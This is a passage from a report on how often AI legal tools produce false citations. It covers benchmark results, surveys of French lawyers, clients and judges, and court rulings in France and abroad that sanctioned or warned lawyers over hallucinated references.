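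Demir tested how recent low-cost models behave when the right authority is missing. Each question shows a passage from an American judgment that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model has to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. The models often chose a wrong holding anyway:

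| Model | Chose a wrong holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

These cheap models ran at their lowest reasoning setting without search, so the strongest models would probably do better. But the situation is common, since an avocat who needs a ruling on unusual facts will often be looking for one that no court has given.

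Demir also checked Gemini's answers against another kind of model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when this second model agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. However, the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir argues that a wrong citation harms a lawyer far more than an unnecessary search, and that evaluators should therefore publish both rates alongside accuracy.

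AI can also look for false citations in a finished document, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, which could check in several steps, found 84.4% of them, so a filing that draws no warnings may still contain errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%. Together the two figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

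### Which errors count

Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese law, separates sources that do not exist from real sources that the model misapplies. These categories correspond to invented and unsupported citations. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), on Saudi and European data protection law, adds trap questions whose correct answer is that no provision exists. A French version might ask for a nonexistent Cour de cassation ruling that lets judges exceed the cap on unfair dismissal compensation in cases of hardship.

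*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) defines hallucination more broadly, as any legal claim that the authority behind it does not support for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. Citing the quashed Paris ruling as current law would count as a hallucination, even if the assistant quoted it word for word. This definition suits court work best because it covers the errors that remain after a database search. It is also the hardest to apply, since graders must know the law and will not always agree.

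### From one country to another

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) measured how much results change with the country. The study used 100 everyday legal problems from online posts about housing, work, family, crime and traffic. For each problem, it asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all current in late 2024, which law would apply in each of three cities. Two lawyers compared the models' summaries with the actual legal texts.

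| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Fewer than 1% of the answers named a law that did not exist. The usual error was a wrong section number or a wrong summary. But only 1.4% of the answers cited case law, so the study provides little evidence about invented judgments.

Curran and colleagues suggest that the models hallucinate more about some places because those places appear less often in their training text, though they did not test this explanation. Their Sydney results are consistent with it. There, 39% of answers that relied on Australia's national employment statute contained a hallucination, compared with all of the answers that relied on the state's tenancy statute.

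The researchers also asked each question ten times. The more often a model repeated the same answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to contain a hallucination. Repeating a question does not verify a citation, but an answer that keeps changing is a reason for extra suspicion.

Models have probably seen far less French legal text than American, which should make them less accurate from memory on French law. But most French law is national and codified, and these results suggest that may help. The Los Angeles answers, which had the fewest errors, drew heavily on a few Californian codes, and answers on Australia's national employment law were much more accurate than those on the state tenancy law.

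American tests of legal AI tools tend to focus on what a court held in a particular case, because precedent binds American courts. French legal questions more often depend on a code article and a few rulings that interpret it. American error rates therefore can't be converted into French ones, although the same kinds of error are likely to occur in French legal work.

### Tests in French

The closest large test comes from Luxembourg, whose Civil Code descends from the French one. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used 168 questions in French on that code and 149 in English on the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. It examined eight systems, each of which paired a search method with a language model. The researchers split every answer into single claims and checked each one, counting an answer as hallucinated if any claim was unsupported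 or contradicted. They then repeated the test for six of the systems on new questions written by an outside legal expert, 71 of them on the Civil Code.

| Search method and model | Hallucinated answers, original Civil Code questions | Hallucinated answers, expert's Civil Code questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, GPT-5 | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| Keyword search, GPT-4 | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| Keyword search, Llama 3 (8B) | 45.8% | 40.8% |
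| Search by meaning, GPT-5 | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| Search by meaning, GPT-4 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| Search by meaning, Llama 3 (8B) | 32.1% | 33.8% |

The small Llama model did badly on both the original questions and the expert's, but GPT-5 with keyword search went from the best result on the original questions to a tie with one of the Llama systems on the expert's. Das and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the systems held up, but these results only partly support that. Anyone who chose a system based on the original questions would have chosen badly for the expert's. All these models are also well behind the current ones.

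A long memo can also be more likely to contain an error than a short answer from the same tool, even if each claim is equally reliable. With keyword search, GPT-5 had almost the same share of false claims on both laws, 1.2% for the Civil Code and 1.5% for the GDPR. But 8.3% of its Civil Code answers and 20.1% of its GDPR answers contained at least one false claim. The GDPR answers averaged about 18 claims, compared with 7.5 for the Civil Code. If each claim has an independent 1.5% chance of being false, an answer with 18 claims has a 1 − 0.985¹⁸ chance of containing an error, or about 24%. The same calculation for 7.5 claims at 1.2% gives about 9%.

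The study's stricter measure counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, so it should never exceed the ordinary rate. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the Civil Code, it is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate. The two measures probably compare the answers with different reference texts. Das and colleagues list expert review of the individual error labels as future work.

Questions with a false premise were a particular problem. On the expert's Civil Code questions of this kind, the systems hallucinated in between 6.5% and 54.8% of their answers, depending on the system. This matters most for people without a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that they describe their problems in everyday words and often hold popular misconceptions, which a model may accept and build on. In the Luxembourg test, the Llama system with keyword search hallucinated on 80% of questions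 typical of citizens and 26% of those typical of legal experts. GPT-5 with the same search did better on the citizens' questions than on the experts'.

Only one of these tests measures answers on French law. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tests two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on 52 fictional foreign workers. The models had to identify the residence permit each worker needed, the documents required and the legal basis, both with and without a search of official texts. The search raised the larger model's accuracy on the type of permit from 50% to 75%, and the smaller one's from 31% to 58%.

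Far fewer recommendations were right in every detail, including the visa and whether the application was a renewal. The larger model's recommendation was fully correct for 13 of the 52 workers without the search and for 18 with it, even though the collection it searched included the relevant law.

The test also measured citations, but only for workers whose permit was entirely right. With the search, the larger model gave 46.6% of the expected legal references, up from 7.7%. This figure accounts for missing references but not extra ones, so it doesn't measure how often the model invented references. The answer key may also favour the system under test, because a Qwen model with retrieval drafted the recommendations that the annotators corrected.

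Other benchmarks that look French do not fill the gap. *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) tests its method on LLeQA, which it calls a "French dataset" but which covers Belgian statutes. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) uses French judgments and asks models to identify the type of court or predict the outcome. According to its subtitle, the answer can already be in the input. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) concerns a reading task, detecting implicit legal citations in French judgments. Neither of the last two papers measures whether an assistant gives an avocat a correct answer with a genuine source.

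### The French products

The CNB's *Grille de lecture* of June 2025 compares French products but gives no error rate or test score for any of them. It lists each tool's functions, language models, data hosting, security measures, certificates and price. Its reliability criteria concern design, such as links to sources and the origin of the model. According to the guide, the Paris bar uses GenIA-L and offered it to avocats free for a year, so many of them may have adopted a product with no published error rate.

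Publishers' assurances are no substitute for accuracy tests. Lexbase says emphatically that its assistant is reliable and points to the lawyers who designed it. When the assistant analyses a user's document, it relies on books, journals, the law in force and the last two years of case law. An older leading ruling, such as the one of May 2022 on the dismissal cap, would therefore reach the user only through commentary. A careful choice of sources is a reason to expect fewer errors, but it does not show how many the assistant makes.

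The CNB recommends that avocats test AI tools and suggests modelling the tests on LegalBench, an American collection of legal reasoning tasks. Such tests would miss much of the danger because, according to *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, LegalBench tests reasoning about texts provided with the question, not whether the AI cites real law when it has to supply the source itself.

A bar or law school could build a better French test from the methods above. It would need questions from practising avocats, including some that rest on quashed rulings or repealed articles and some for which no supporting judgment exists. Graders would count invented citations, wrong references, unsupported citations and refusals separately, and record the date and version of each product. Publishers could not withdraw their results. The organisers would have to repeat the test whenever a publisher changed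 its model. They might also need the publishers' permission, since Magesh and colleagues found that legal AI products have far more restrictive terms of use than other AI systems.

LexisNexis could at least publish the questions and scores from its in-house checks of Lexis+ AI. Avocats could then examine them, although the company would still be testing its own product.

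## Surveys of lawyers, their clients and judges

The main French products have not been independently tested for accuracy, so the best large-scale evidence on how they work in practice comes from their users. In spring 2025 the polling firm Viavoice and its partner Les Temps Nouveaux questioned avocats and their clients for the CNB. Their study measures use and opinion, not how often the tools are wrong.

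### The study for the CNB

*L'intelligence artificielle et la profession d'avocat* (Combe, Genty and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online survey of avocats conducted between 17 April and 27 May 2025. The CNB supplied 77,598 email contacts, and 4,457 avocats responded, about 6%. Viavoice weighted the answers by sex, seniority, region, type of practice and size of bar. Its researchers also interviewed 36 avocats, at least 11 of whom did not use generative AI, for about an hour each.

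With 4,457 answers, chance alone would shift a result by only a point or two. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer an email about it, and weighting by region or seniority cannot correct for that. The survey found that 62% of avocats used generative AI at work. If only 40% of those who did not reply used it, the true figure for everyone contacted would be about 41%.

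### How many avocats use it

In a Viavoice survey of avocats, 62% said they used generative AI in their professional life (15% "often", 17% "regularly" and 30% "sometimes"). Another 28% had never used it but would like to, and 9% had no interest in it.

These options are vague, since an avocat who opens ChatGPT every Friday could choose any of the three. Barreau de Paris' *Commission ouverte droit & Ethique de l’IA* (2026), the slides for a Paris bar meeting in June 2026, includes an audience poll with clearer options: never, monthly, weekly or daily. Some of Viavoice's interviewees also did not distinguish generative AI from older software such as dictation programs. An avocat could therefore report using generative AI when they had not, or use it in a new feature of a legal database without realising.

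Use varied more with the type of practice than with age. It was 74% among avocats who mainly served businesses and 49% among those who mainly served individuals. In firms of more than 100 avocats it was 86%, compared with 57% for those working alone. In Paris it was 73%, compared with 45% in bars of up to 100 members. Among avocats under 35 it was 68%, compared with 61% among those aged 50 and over.

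Litigators seemed to be behind in using generative AI. Only 16% of avocats who did mostly or only court work described their firm as advanced in its use, compared with 35% of those who mostly gave advice. In spring 2025 the tools were therefore most common in large firms that advise companies, and less common among the avocats who write most court filings.

### A higher figure from eleven countries

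The legal information company Wolters Kluwer found much wider use, reporting in its *2026 Future Ready Lawyer Survey Report* (2026) that 92% of legal professionals use at least one AI tool. It surveyed 810 lawyers online in August 2025, in the United States, China and nine European countries, including France.

The report gives no separate figure for France. If the sample was split evenly across countries, it included about 74 French lawyers, too few for a precise national estimate. Wolters Kluwer counted company lawyers as well as those in law firms, and asked about any AI tool, which could include translation or document-sorting software. Both results could therefore be accurate. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in legal AI, and the foreword to its report promotes Libra, a legal AI assistant it recently bought. For French avocats, the Viavoice figure is the better guide, despite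 its low response rate.

### Tools and tasks

Viavoice asked about tools only among the 3,023 avocats who used generative AI themselves or worked in a firm where someone else did. The percentages below therefore show which tools were present in firms, not which ones each avocat used.

| Tool | Type | Share of these avocats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General chatbot | 64% |
| Doctrine | Legal | 30% |
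| GenIA-L | Legal | 27% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | General assistant | 22% |
| Lexbase | Legal | 19% |
| Lexis+ AI | Legal | 13% |
| Mistral | General chatbot | 10% |
| Predictice | Legal | 9% |
| Lamyline | Legal | 8% |
| Gemini | General chatbot | 7% |

Of these avocats, 53% reported both general and legal tools in their firm, 23% only general tools and 21% only legal ones. The Paris bar's free offer probably explains part of GenIA-L's share, since interviewees from Paris firms mentioned the tool most.

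The evidence on what avocats use the tools for comes mainly from the interviews. The most common uses were legal research, help with drafting and routine office work, according to the Conseil national des barreaux's *L'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), the published summary of the study. Few avocats used the tools to write court submissions, plan a strategy or predict the outcome of a case. Avocats tended to use general chatbots for letters and legal tools for research. One 26-year-old avocat often used ChatGPT for wording but did not trust it at all on legal concepts.

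### Errors and checking

Avocats trusted legal tools more than general chatbots, as Combe and colleagues found when they asked about each type separately.

| Answer | General chatbot | Legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the answers | 34% | 54% |
| Satisfied with the answers | 64% | 70% |
| Thinks it helps to give a better legal answer | 55% | 75% |
| Tries to check the answers | 92% | 90% |
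| Tries to check, "yes, definitely" | 71% | 59% |

About nine in ten avocats said they tried to check the answers from both general and legal AI tools, but fewer said so emphatically about legal tools. Legal tools can still produce unsupported citations.

The question about checking was also broad. An avocat who reads every cited judgment and one who only clicks a link to see whether it works could both answer "yes, definitely". Avocats also have a professional duty to check their work, and the survey was for the body that sets their rules, so respondents had a reason to say they check. The share who check thoroughly is therefore probably lower than reported. Even if the figures were exact, 62% of the CNB's contact list would be about 48,000 users, so if one in ten did not check, that would be several thousand avocats.

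Viavoice also asked users an open question about the main limits of generative AI and analysed a random selection of 1,010 answers. Unreliable or poor-quality information came up in 46% of them, time lost on checking in 11% and unreliable sources in 8%. These figures count the avocats who mentioned each problem and don't measure how often it occurred.

In interviews, avocats reported invented judgments, especially from ChatGPT, as well as outdated law, misinterpretations and answers that did not fit the client's case. They also reported confusion between arguments and answers, which may mean that the tools presented a party's argument as the court's view. A tax avocat in a large firm found legal AI very good at describing a rule in general, but it did poorly when he needed to weigh case law against parliamentary debates and the opinions of the officials who advise the Conseil d'État.

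Interviewees complained that they had to check everything a general chatbot produced and so lost the time they had saved. Yet 90% of users thought these chatbots let them work faster. Both could be true if avocats use chatbots mainly for letters, which take little checking. Or some may check less than they claim.

### Avocats who refuse

Viavoice asked the 421 avocats who did not want to use generative AI at work for their reasons, and they could give several. Most (70%) distrusted the results, 44% feared for the confidentiality of their data, and 42% saw no benefit for their work. Only 10% said they were uncomfortable with digital tools.

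Some interviewees had tried the tools and found the answers poor. Others thought the tools were incompatible with professional secrecy. One criminal lawyer asked whether he could put the file of a judicial investigation, which has its own secrecy rules, into such software. Avocats in criminal and family law felt that their work depended more on human contact and that AI concerned them less.

Doubts about ethics were common among users too. In the whole sample, 81% thought generative AI raised questions of professional ethics, and 59% expected it to make avocats' answers more alike.

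### Clients

For private clients, Combe and colleagues conducted online surveys of 1,000 people who had used an avocat in the previous five years and a representative sample of 1,000 French adults from 13 to 24 March 2025. For business clients, *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la profession d'avocat* (Combe, Genty and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 622 companies between 17 March and 24 April.

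| | Private clients | Business clients |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI for a legal matter | 48% | 43% |
| Asked simple questions about rights and duties | 37% | 33% |
| Generated legal letters, complaints or model contracts | 29% | 27% |
| Used it to understand contracts or judgments | 30% | 26% |
| Users who were confident in the answers | 73% | 66% |
| Users who tried to check the answers | 74% | 74% |

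A single try counted as use. Viavoice also asked private clients about "AI" in general and defined generative AI only later in the questionnaire, so the 48% may include other software. An online panel probably also overrepresents people who are comfortable with technology. At companies, Viavoice surveyed chief executives and directors outside the legal and tax departments, who may not have known exactly what their legal staff did. Fewer public-sector clients (26%) had tried AI for a legal matter.

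Clients were more confident than avocats and less likely to check AI's answers. The private clients in the interviews often used ChatGPT like a search engine, and few knew what a hallucination was. Some compared its answers with Google, a professional or another AI tool, though a second AI tool is a weak check because it can make the same mistake. One woman described ChatGPT as "the Bible" and stopped searching once it had confirmed what she thought. Of the 37% of private clients who had asked AI simple legal questions, about a third did not intend to do so again.

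The surveys contain little about self-represented litigants. In the national sample, 234 people had dealt with a legal problem without an avocat, and 14% of them had looked for information with ChatGPT or another AI tool. That is only about 33 people, and some may have settled the matter through an insurer or a conciliator without going to court. Among avocats' clients who had once handled a problem alone, the figure was 25%. One man interviewed had prepared an employment tribunal case using only AI. He did not need an avocat for that court, so perhaps no lawyer read the file before the court received it.

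### Use that goes undeclared

Among the 2,746 avocats who used AI at work, 71% never told their clients, 15% sometimes did and 5% always did. Three quarters of all avocats regarded using AI as a matter of their own working methods, but 79% of private clients and 70% of companies wanted to be told.

Colleagues may not know either. One avocat told Viavoice that she had decided on her own to use AI and thought she was the only one in her firm who did. If she uses it to draft a filing for a partner, the partner can sign the filing and still truthfully answer "never" to the survey. The Barreau de Paris slides list this indirect use by partners as a separate topic.

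Clients can also bring their avocat research done with AI. Of the private clients surveyed, 23% had used AI on a case after hiring an avocat, and 41% of these wanted to check the avocat's approach. Some clients in the interviews had suggested case law. Some avocats refused to read such material, while one partner in a small firm said he would gladly use a judgment that suited his plan, because the client had saved him the research. If he did not look the judgment up, he could give the court a false citation without having used AI on the case himself.

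### Judges

The evidence on judges begins with a trade union's reply to two senators rather than a survey. In late 2024 the senators asked the main union of judges and prosecutors in the judicial courts whether its members used generative AI at work and whether they had encountered hallucinations. The Union syndicale des magistrats' *Réponses à Madame Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie et Monsieur Christophe-André Frassa* (2024), dated 15 November, states that to the union's knowledge its members did not use generative AI, and describes them as extremely cautious about such tools.

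The union did not claim to have polled its members, and its answer does not cover the administrative courts. A judge who tried ChatGPT on a difficult point had little reason to tell the union. Four months after the union answered, half of French adults told Viavoice that they used AI, so it seems likely that at least one judge had tried it at work. The answer also predates the Ministry of Justice's June 2025 strategy for bringing generative AI into its staff's daily work.

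The union was more concerned about avocats. It saw a definite risk that they would have better tools than the courts, and that small firms could not afford the tools large ones used. It suggested asking each avocat which tool they had used, because different products found different case law for the same problem. It also wanted the courts to work with the bars to ensure that avocats checked AI material before filing it. The senators reported that judges in the administrative courts worried that AI would make filings much longer.

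The union also described an experiment that shows why judges' own accounts of AI may be unreliable. The national school for judges and prosecutors gave trainees and serving magistrats a divorce file in which a wife asked for a compensatory payment. Half also received an expert report, based on an algorithm trained on appeal rulings, that gave a 97% chance of an award and an average amount of €40,000. Those who saw the report used its range to set the payment, without necessarily realising it. In a criminal case about a shaken baby, a statistical estimate had no such effect.

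The algorithm was not generative AI, but the result suggests that a judge could be influenced by a tool and sincerely deny it. In a second experiment, trainees who had learned to operate the payment calculator themselves were influenced more strongly, even though they also compared its results with those of other calculators.

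## Rulings on false citations filed by lawyers

About nine in ten avocats who use generative AI told Viavoice that they try to check its answers. Court rulings record a few of the cases where that check failed or nobody made one. In December 2025, two French courts remarked on false citations in avocats' filings, and a third did so in February 2026. All three told the avocat to verify references in future but, unlike some courts abroad, imposed no penalty.

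### Périgueux, 18 December 2025

A claimant before the tribunal judiciaire de Périgueux cited case law without attaching the judgments, according to *Newsletter #169* (2026) from the French law firm Fidal. The court raised this as a preliminary matter and observed that the references did not appear to correspond to published decisions. For example, it noted that appeal no. 16-26694 belongs to a Cour de cassation ruling of 24 May 2018. It invited the claimant and his lawyer to check in future that references from search engines or AI were not "hallucinations".

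The number in the example is genuine, so something else in the citation must have been wrong. The avocat may have had a real judgment in mind and given it the wrong number, or a tool may have made up the whole citation and happened to produce a number that exists. The Cour de cassation registers many thousands of appeals a year, so an invented number in the correct form can easily belong to an unrelated case. Checking only whether the number exists will miss the error, but checking the date will reveal it.

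Commentators disagree about the Périgueux judgment's case number. Fidal gives 25/00509, while Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by an international law firm, gives 23/00452. The numbers differ in both year and serial number, so the discrepancy is more than a single typing error. Unless the court joined two cases, one of the firms has published a wrong reference. Both firms give the same court and date, which are safer to use when searching for the judgment.

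### Orléans and Bordeaux

Eleven days later, on 29 December 2025, the tribunal administratif d'Orléans ruled on a case brought by a man called Mr B in the published text (no. 2506461). His avocat had filed about fifteen false references. Morgan Lewis cites the ruling in its list of what can go wrong: no judgment has the number given (an invented citation), the court did not rule on the date given (a wrong reference), or the judgment has nothing to do with the argument (an unsupported citation).

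The Périgueux court had addressed both lawyer and client, but the Orléans court addressed only the avocat. It wrote that he needed to verify the cited judgments, which he had not attached, before coming to court. It added that in future he should make sure references "found by any means whatsoever" were not a "hallucination" or a "confabulation", a psychiatric term for a false memory recounted in good faith.

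With this wording, the court did not have to decide whether the avocat had used AI. That is sensible, because a judge usually cannot tell, and the duty to check is the same wherever the error comes from.

On 26 February 2026 the cour administrative d'appel de Bordeaux repeated the Orléans wording in urgent proceedings (no. 25BX02906). The Bordeaux court does not hear appeals from Orléans and was not obliged to follow a lower court. The passage seems to be becoming a standard paragraph that judges can reuse to write warnings quickly.

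Fidal quotes six of the references at issue in Bordeaux:

| Court named | Date given | Number or party given |
|---|---|---|
| Conseil d'État | 23 September 1987 | Ministre du travail v. Sté Ambulances 2000 |
| Conseil d'État | 14 November 2018 | No. 420055 |
| Tribunal des conflits | 17 June 2019 | No. 4153 |
| Conseil d'État | 25 August 2025 | Commune de Massat |
| Conseil d'État | 7 February 2018 | No. 409302 |
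| Conseil d'État | 11 January 2007 | Association SOS Racisme |

The court stated that the last two references do not exist. Fidal describes the references as fictitious and generated by AI, but its quotation omits the court's words after each of the other four. Some of those four may have been real numbers attached to the wrong case, as in Périgueux. The court did not determine where the avocat had found the references.

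The table shows how plausible names can help such citations get past a busy reader. SOS Racisme is a well-known anti-racism association and Massat is a real commune in the Pyrenees, so either could appear in a Conseil d'État case. But all six references name top courts, whose rulings are the easiest to check. A search of the Conseil d'État's open-data site should have shown within minutes whether the 2025 ruling existed.

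All three courts noted that the filing did not include the judgments it cited. If avocats attached every judgment they cite, they would have to find each one, and the opponent and the judge could read it without a search. That would stop most invented citations and wrong references. An avocat could still misdescribe an attached judgment, but the other side could see this at once.

### Why French judges only warned

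Neither law firm reports who won the three cases. According to Morgan Lewis, the warnings had no financial or professional consequences. The court in Périgueux kept its remark separate from the claims, which is consistent with the modest role of case law in French filings.

False citations can still harm a client. Morgan Lewis points out that AI errors lead parties to make unfounded arguments, which judges reject. If an avocat relies on a ruling that no court gave, the client may lose on that point, and the published judgment may never link the loss to the citation.

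French law also gives judges few direct ways to punish an avocat for a bad reference. Morgan Lewis notes that no rule forbids using generative AI to support a legal argument. A judge can fine someone for an abusive claim, but the litigant pays that fine. When deciding how much of the winner's costs the loser must pay, a judge can consider fairness, and so perhaps the time the other side wasted on false references, but the client pays these costs too. The profession's own bodies are mainly responsible for discipline.

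Filing forged evidence is far more serious than filing a false citation, since it can lead to a conviction for forgery or attempted fraud on the court. Morgan Lewis cites the Dawes case, in which a client gave his lawyers a fake document to secure an acquittal. The Paris courts acquitted the lawyers of complicity in 2023 and again on appeal in 2025, because the client had deceived them as well. These offences require intent, whereas an avocat who files an invented citation without checking it has been careless.

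A warning can still hurt an avocat's reputation if the published judgment gives the avocat's name. The Ludet group's proposal to mask avocats' names in open data would remove much of that effect.

Morgan Lewis wrote on 18 March 2026 that no French court had yet sanctioned a lawyer for relying on AI hallucinations. That was three months after the Périgueux judgment, too soon to show how French judges will treat a lawyer who ignores a warning. Fidal expected that courts might become stricter as such cases multiplied. The March finding does not cover the rest of 2026, when some foreign courts became stricter.

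### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known foreign case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided on 22 June 2023. A passenger sued the airline Avianca for personal injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim. The passenger's lawyers had only a limited subscription to a legal database, so they used ChatGPT to research their reply. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database of such rulings, records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations.

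When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and they contained further false citations. Attaching a judgment is therefore a safeguard only if the copy comes from an official site or a legal publisher.

Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and he punished them for refusing to correct the record as well as for the original error.

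The judge in *Mata* drew his power to sanction from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A judge who finds otherwise can sanction the lawyer and hold the firm jointly responsible. Sanctions can be much heavier than in *Mata*. In July 2025 a federal court in Alabama disqualified lawyers from the rest of a case, according to Morgan Lewis. State laws and professional rules can add further penalties.

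American judges do not punish every error, however. In *Gharavi v. Google* (January 2026), a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. The false citation came from Bloomberg Law, a professional legal information service. The Californian judge refused to impose sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. A French judge might be similarly lenient with an avocat who copied a false reference from a French publisher's AI assistant, but could also object that the avocat should have checked it in the publisher's own database.

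Courts also sometimes reverse sanctions on review. In an Arizona case from the same month, one judge found that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by failing to verify citations and imposed several sanctions. The court later reversed all of them, then restored two on other grounds, revoking the lawyer's permission to appear in the case and striking out the brief.

### *Specter Aviation*

Commentators often mention the Québec case *Specter Aviation* alongside *Mata*, but the man who had to pay in *Specter Aviation* was representing himself. *Quand l'IA s'invite au tribunal* (Petit and Deschênes, 2025) explains that the dispute concerned a request for Québec's Superior Court to approve an arbitration award. On 1 October 2025 the court ordered him to pay 5,000 Canadian dollars for eight hallucinated citations.

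The court relied on article 342 of Québec's Code of Civil Procedure, which allows a judge to respond to substantial breaches in the conduct of a case by ordering one party to pay another a fair sum towards legal costs. The article is not specific to AI, and the judge can use it without a separate disciplinary process. Because the party pays, a similar rule in France would not by itself allow judges to sanction avocats.

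*Specter Aviation* is more useful as a guide to what judges regard as serious. In that Québec case, a person without legal training had to pay 5,000 dollars for eight false references in one filing, whereas a professional in Orléans whose filing contained around fifteen received only a paragraph of advice. Petit and Deschênes describe the Québec courts as open to AI when the user has verified the output and can trace it to official sources, so the courts differ more in the penalty than in their attitude to the tools.

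### A two-year ban in Strasbourg

The strictest recent decision that could affect French avocats comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against France and the other Council of Europe member states. Its president barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing or assisting applicants in both pending and new cases, according to the Court's press release of 18 November, *Une avocate roumaine interdite pendant deux ans de représenter des requérants* (2026).

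Her written observations cited nonexistent cases, made-up paragraphs of genuine judgments, and real rulings that were irrelevant or plainly contradicted her argument. The made-up paragraphs are especially hard to catch because a search will find the judgment, with the right name and date, and the reader discovers the problem only by looking for the paragraph.

The lawyer admitted using AI to draft the observations and called the errors "inaccuracies". The chamber hearing the case disagreed, finding repeated and substantial errors. She conceded that she had not sufficiently checked all the case law, which the chamber considered a euphemism because she had not checked some references at all. A quick search of HUDOC, the European Court of Human Rights' free database, would have exposed many of the errors.

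The chamber derived the duty to check from Romanian law on the legal profession and from the Court's own case law. It held that the lawyer should have compared every reference and argument from the AI tools with an authoritative source. It also took into account the considerable time the Court had spent verifying her observations and corresponding with the other parties.

The Court banned her under Rule 44D of the Rules of Court, which requires "exceptional circumstances". Before deciding, it asked the lawyer, the Romanian government and the Romanian bar for comments. She can later ask to regain her right to represent applicants. The ban did not affect the other lawyer in the case.

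Rule 44D also applies to French avocats who take cases to Strasbourg. The decision does not bind French courts in their own proceedings or stop the Romanian lawyer from appearing before courts in Romania, but it means an avocat could receive a warning in Bordeaux and a long ban in Strasbourg for the same kind of filing.

Other courts had also become stricter by then. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (June 2026) describes an American lawyer who, after a judge found fabricated quotations in a brief, admitted writing it with Claude. The lawyer had to pay a fine and take a course on using AI properly.

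### Charlotin's database

Charlotin, a French legal researcher, tries to list every ruling in the world on hallucinated material in court. He had identified 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. An earlier version of his list, whose latest case dates from 23 January 2026, had 912, so the total grew by about 60% in less than four months. Part of that growth may come from older rulings he added late.

Charlotin normally includes a case if the court found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated content, and if it gave the matter more than a passing mention. An accusation by the opponent is not enough. He makes exceptions for some rulings in which someone alleged the use of AI but the court did not confirm it, and he calls this a judgment call. He invites readers to send him cases. He has some commercial interest in the subject, since he has built a reference checker, PelAIkan, which he offers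 to demonstrate to readers.

The database also uses results from the checker, PelAIkan. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations. PelAIkan detected at least two, and the database entry records one fabricated judgment.

The fifty most recent entries in Charlotin's earlier version cover 9 to 23 January 2026. Of these, 44 come from the United States, three from Israel, one each from Chile, the United Kingdom and Australia, and none from France. Self-represented litigants account for 28, lawyers for 21 and a prosecutor for one. Only three entries name a tool. For most of the others, Charlotin marks the use of AI as "implied", meaning that someone inferred it from the errors.

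The outcomes of the 21 lawyers' cases are more varied than a comparison between France and *Mata* would suggest.

| Outcome for the lawyer's side | Cases |
|---|---|
| Warning only | 4 |
| None recorded | 4 |
| Fine, costs order or refusal of costs | 3 |
| Other order, for example to inform the client | 3 |
| Referral to the bar | 2 |
| Order to explain the error | 2 |
| Loss of permission to appear | 1 |
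| Claim dismissed | 1 |
| Request for sanctions refused | 1 |

In eight of the 21 cases the lawyer received a warning or nothing, much as in France. An order to explain the error can lead to a sanction later, so the table probably understates the penalties. American courts have stronger powers than French ones and sometimes use them, but they also commonly give only a warning.

The January entries classify errors as fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources or outdated law. These categories cover invented and unsupported citations well, but none is specific to a real judgment cited with the wrong number or date, which may have been the problem in the Périgueux example.

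### Why a count of rulings is not an error rate

An error rate cannot be calculated from Charlotin's database. It includes only some of the errors, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with generative AI or how many citations those filings contained.

Even the highest figure is incomplete. For a false citation to enter the database, the person who filed it must have missed it, the opponent or the judge must have noticed it, and the judge must have written about it. Charlotin must then have found the ruling or heard about it from someone else. A judge who cannot find a cited case may simply ignore it, leaving no record. Charlotin states that he does not track all false citations or all AI use in court.

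These filters differ between countries. Suppose that lawyers file 1,000 documents with false citations in each of two countries. In the first, judges remark on half of them and the courts publish every ruling, which produces 500 published cases. In the second, judges remark on a tenth and the courts publish a fifth of those rulings, which produces 20. The first country would seem to have 25 times as many of these filings as the second, although both have the same number.

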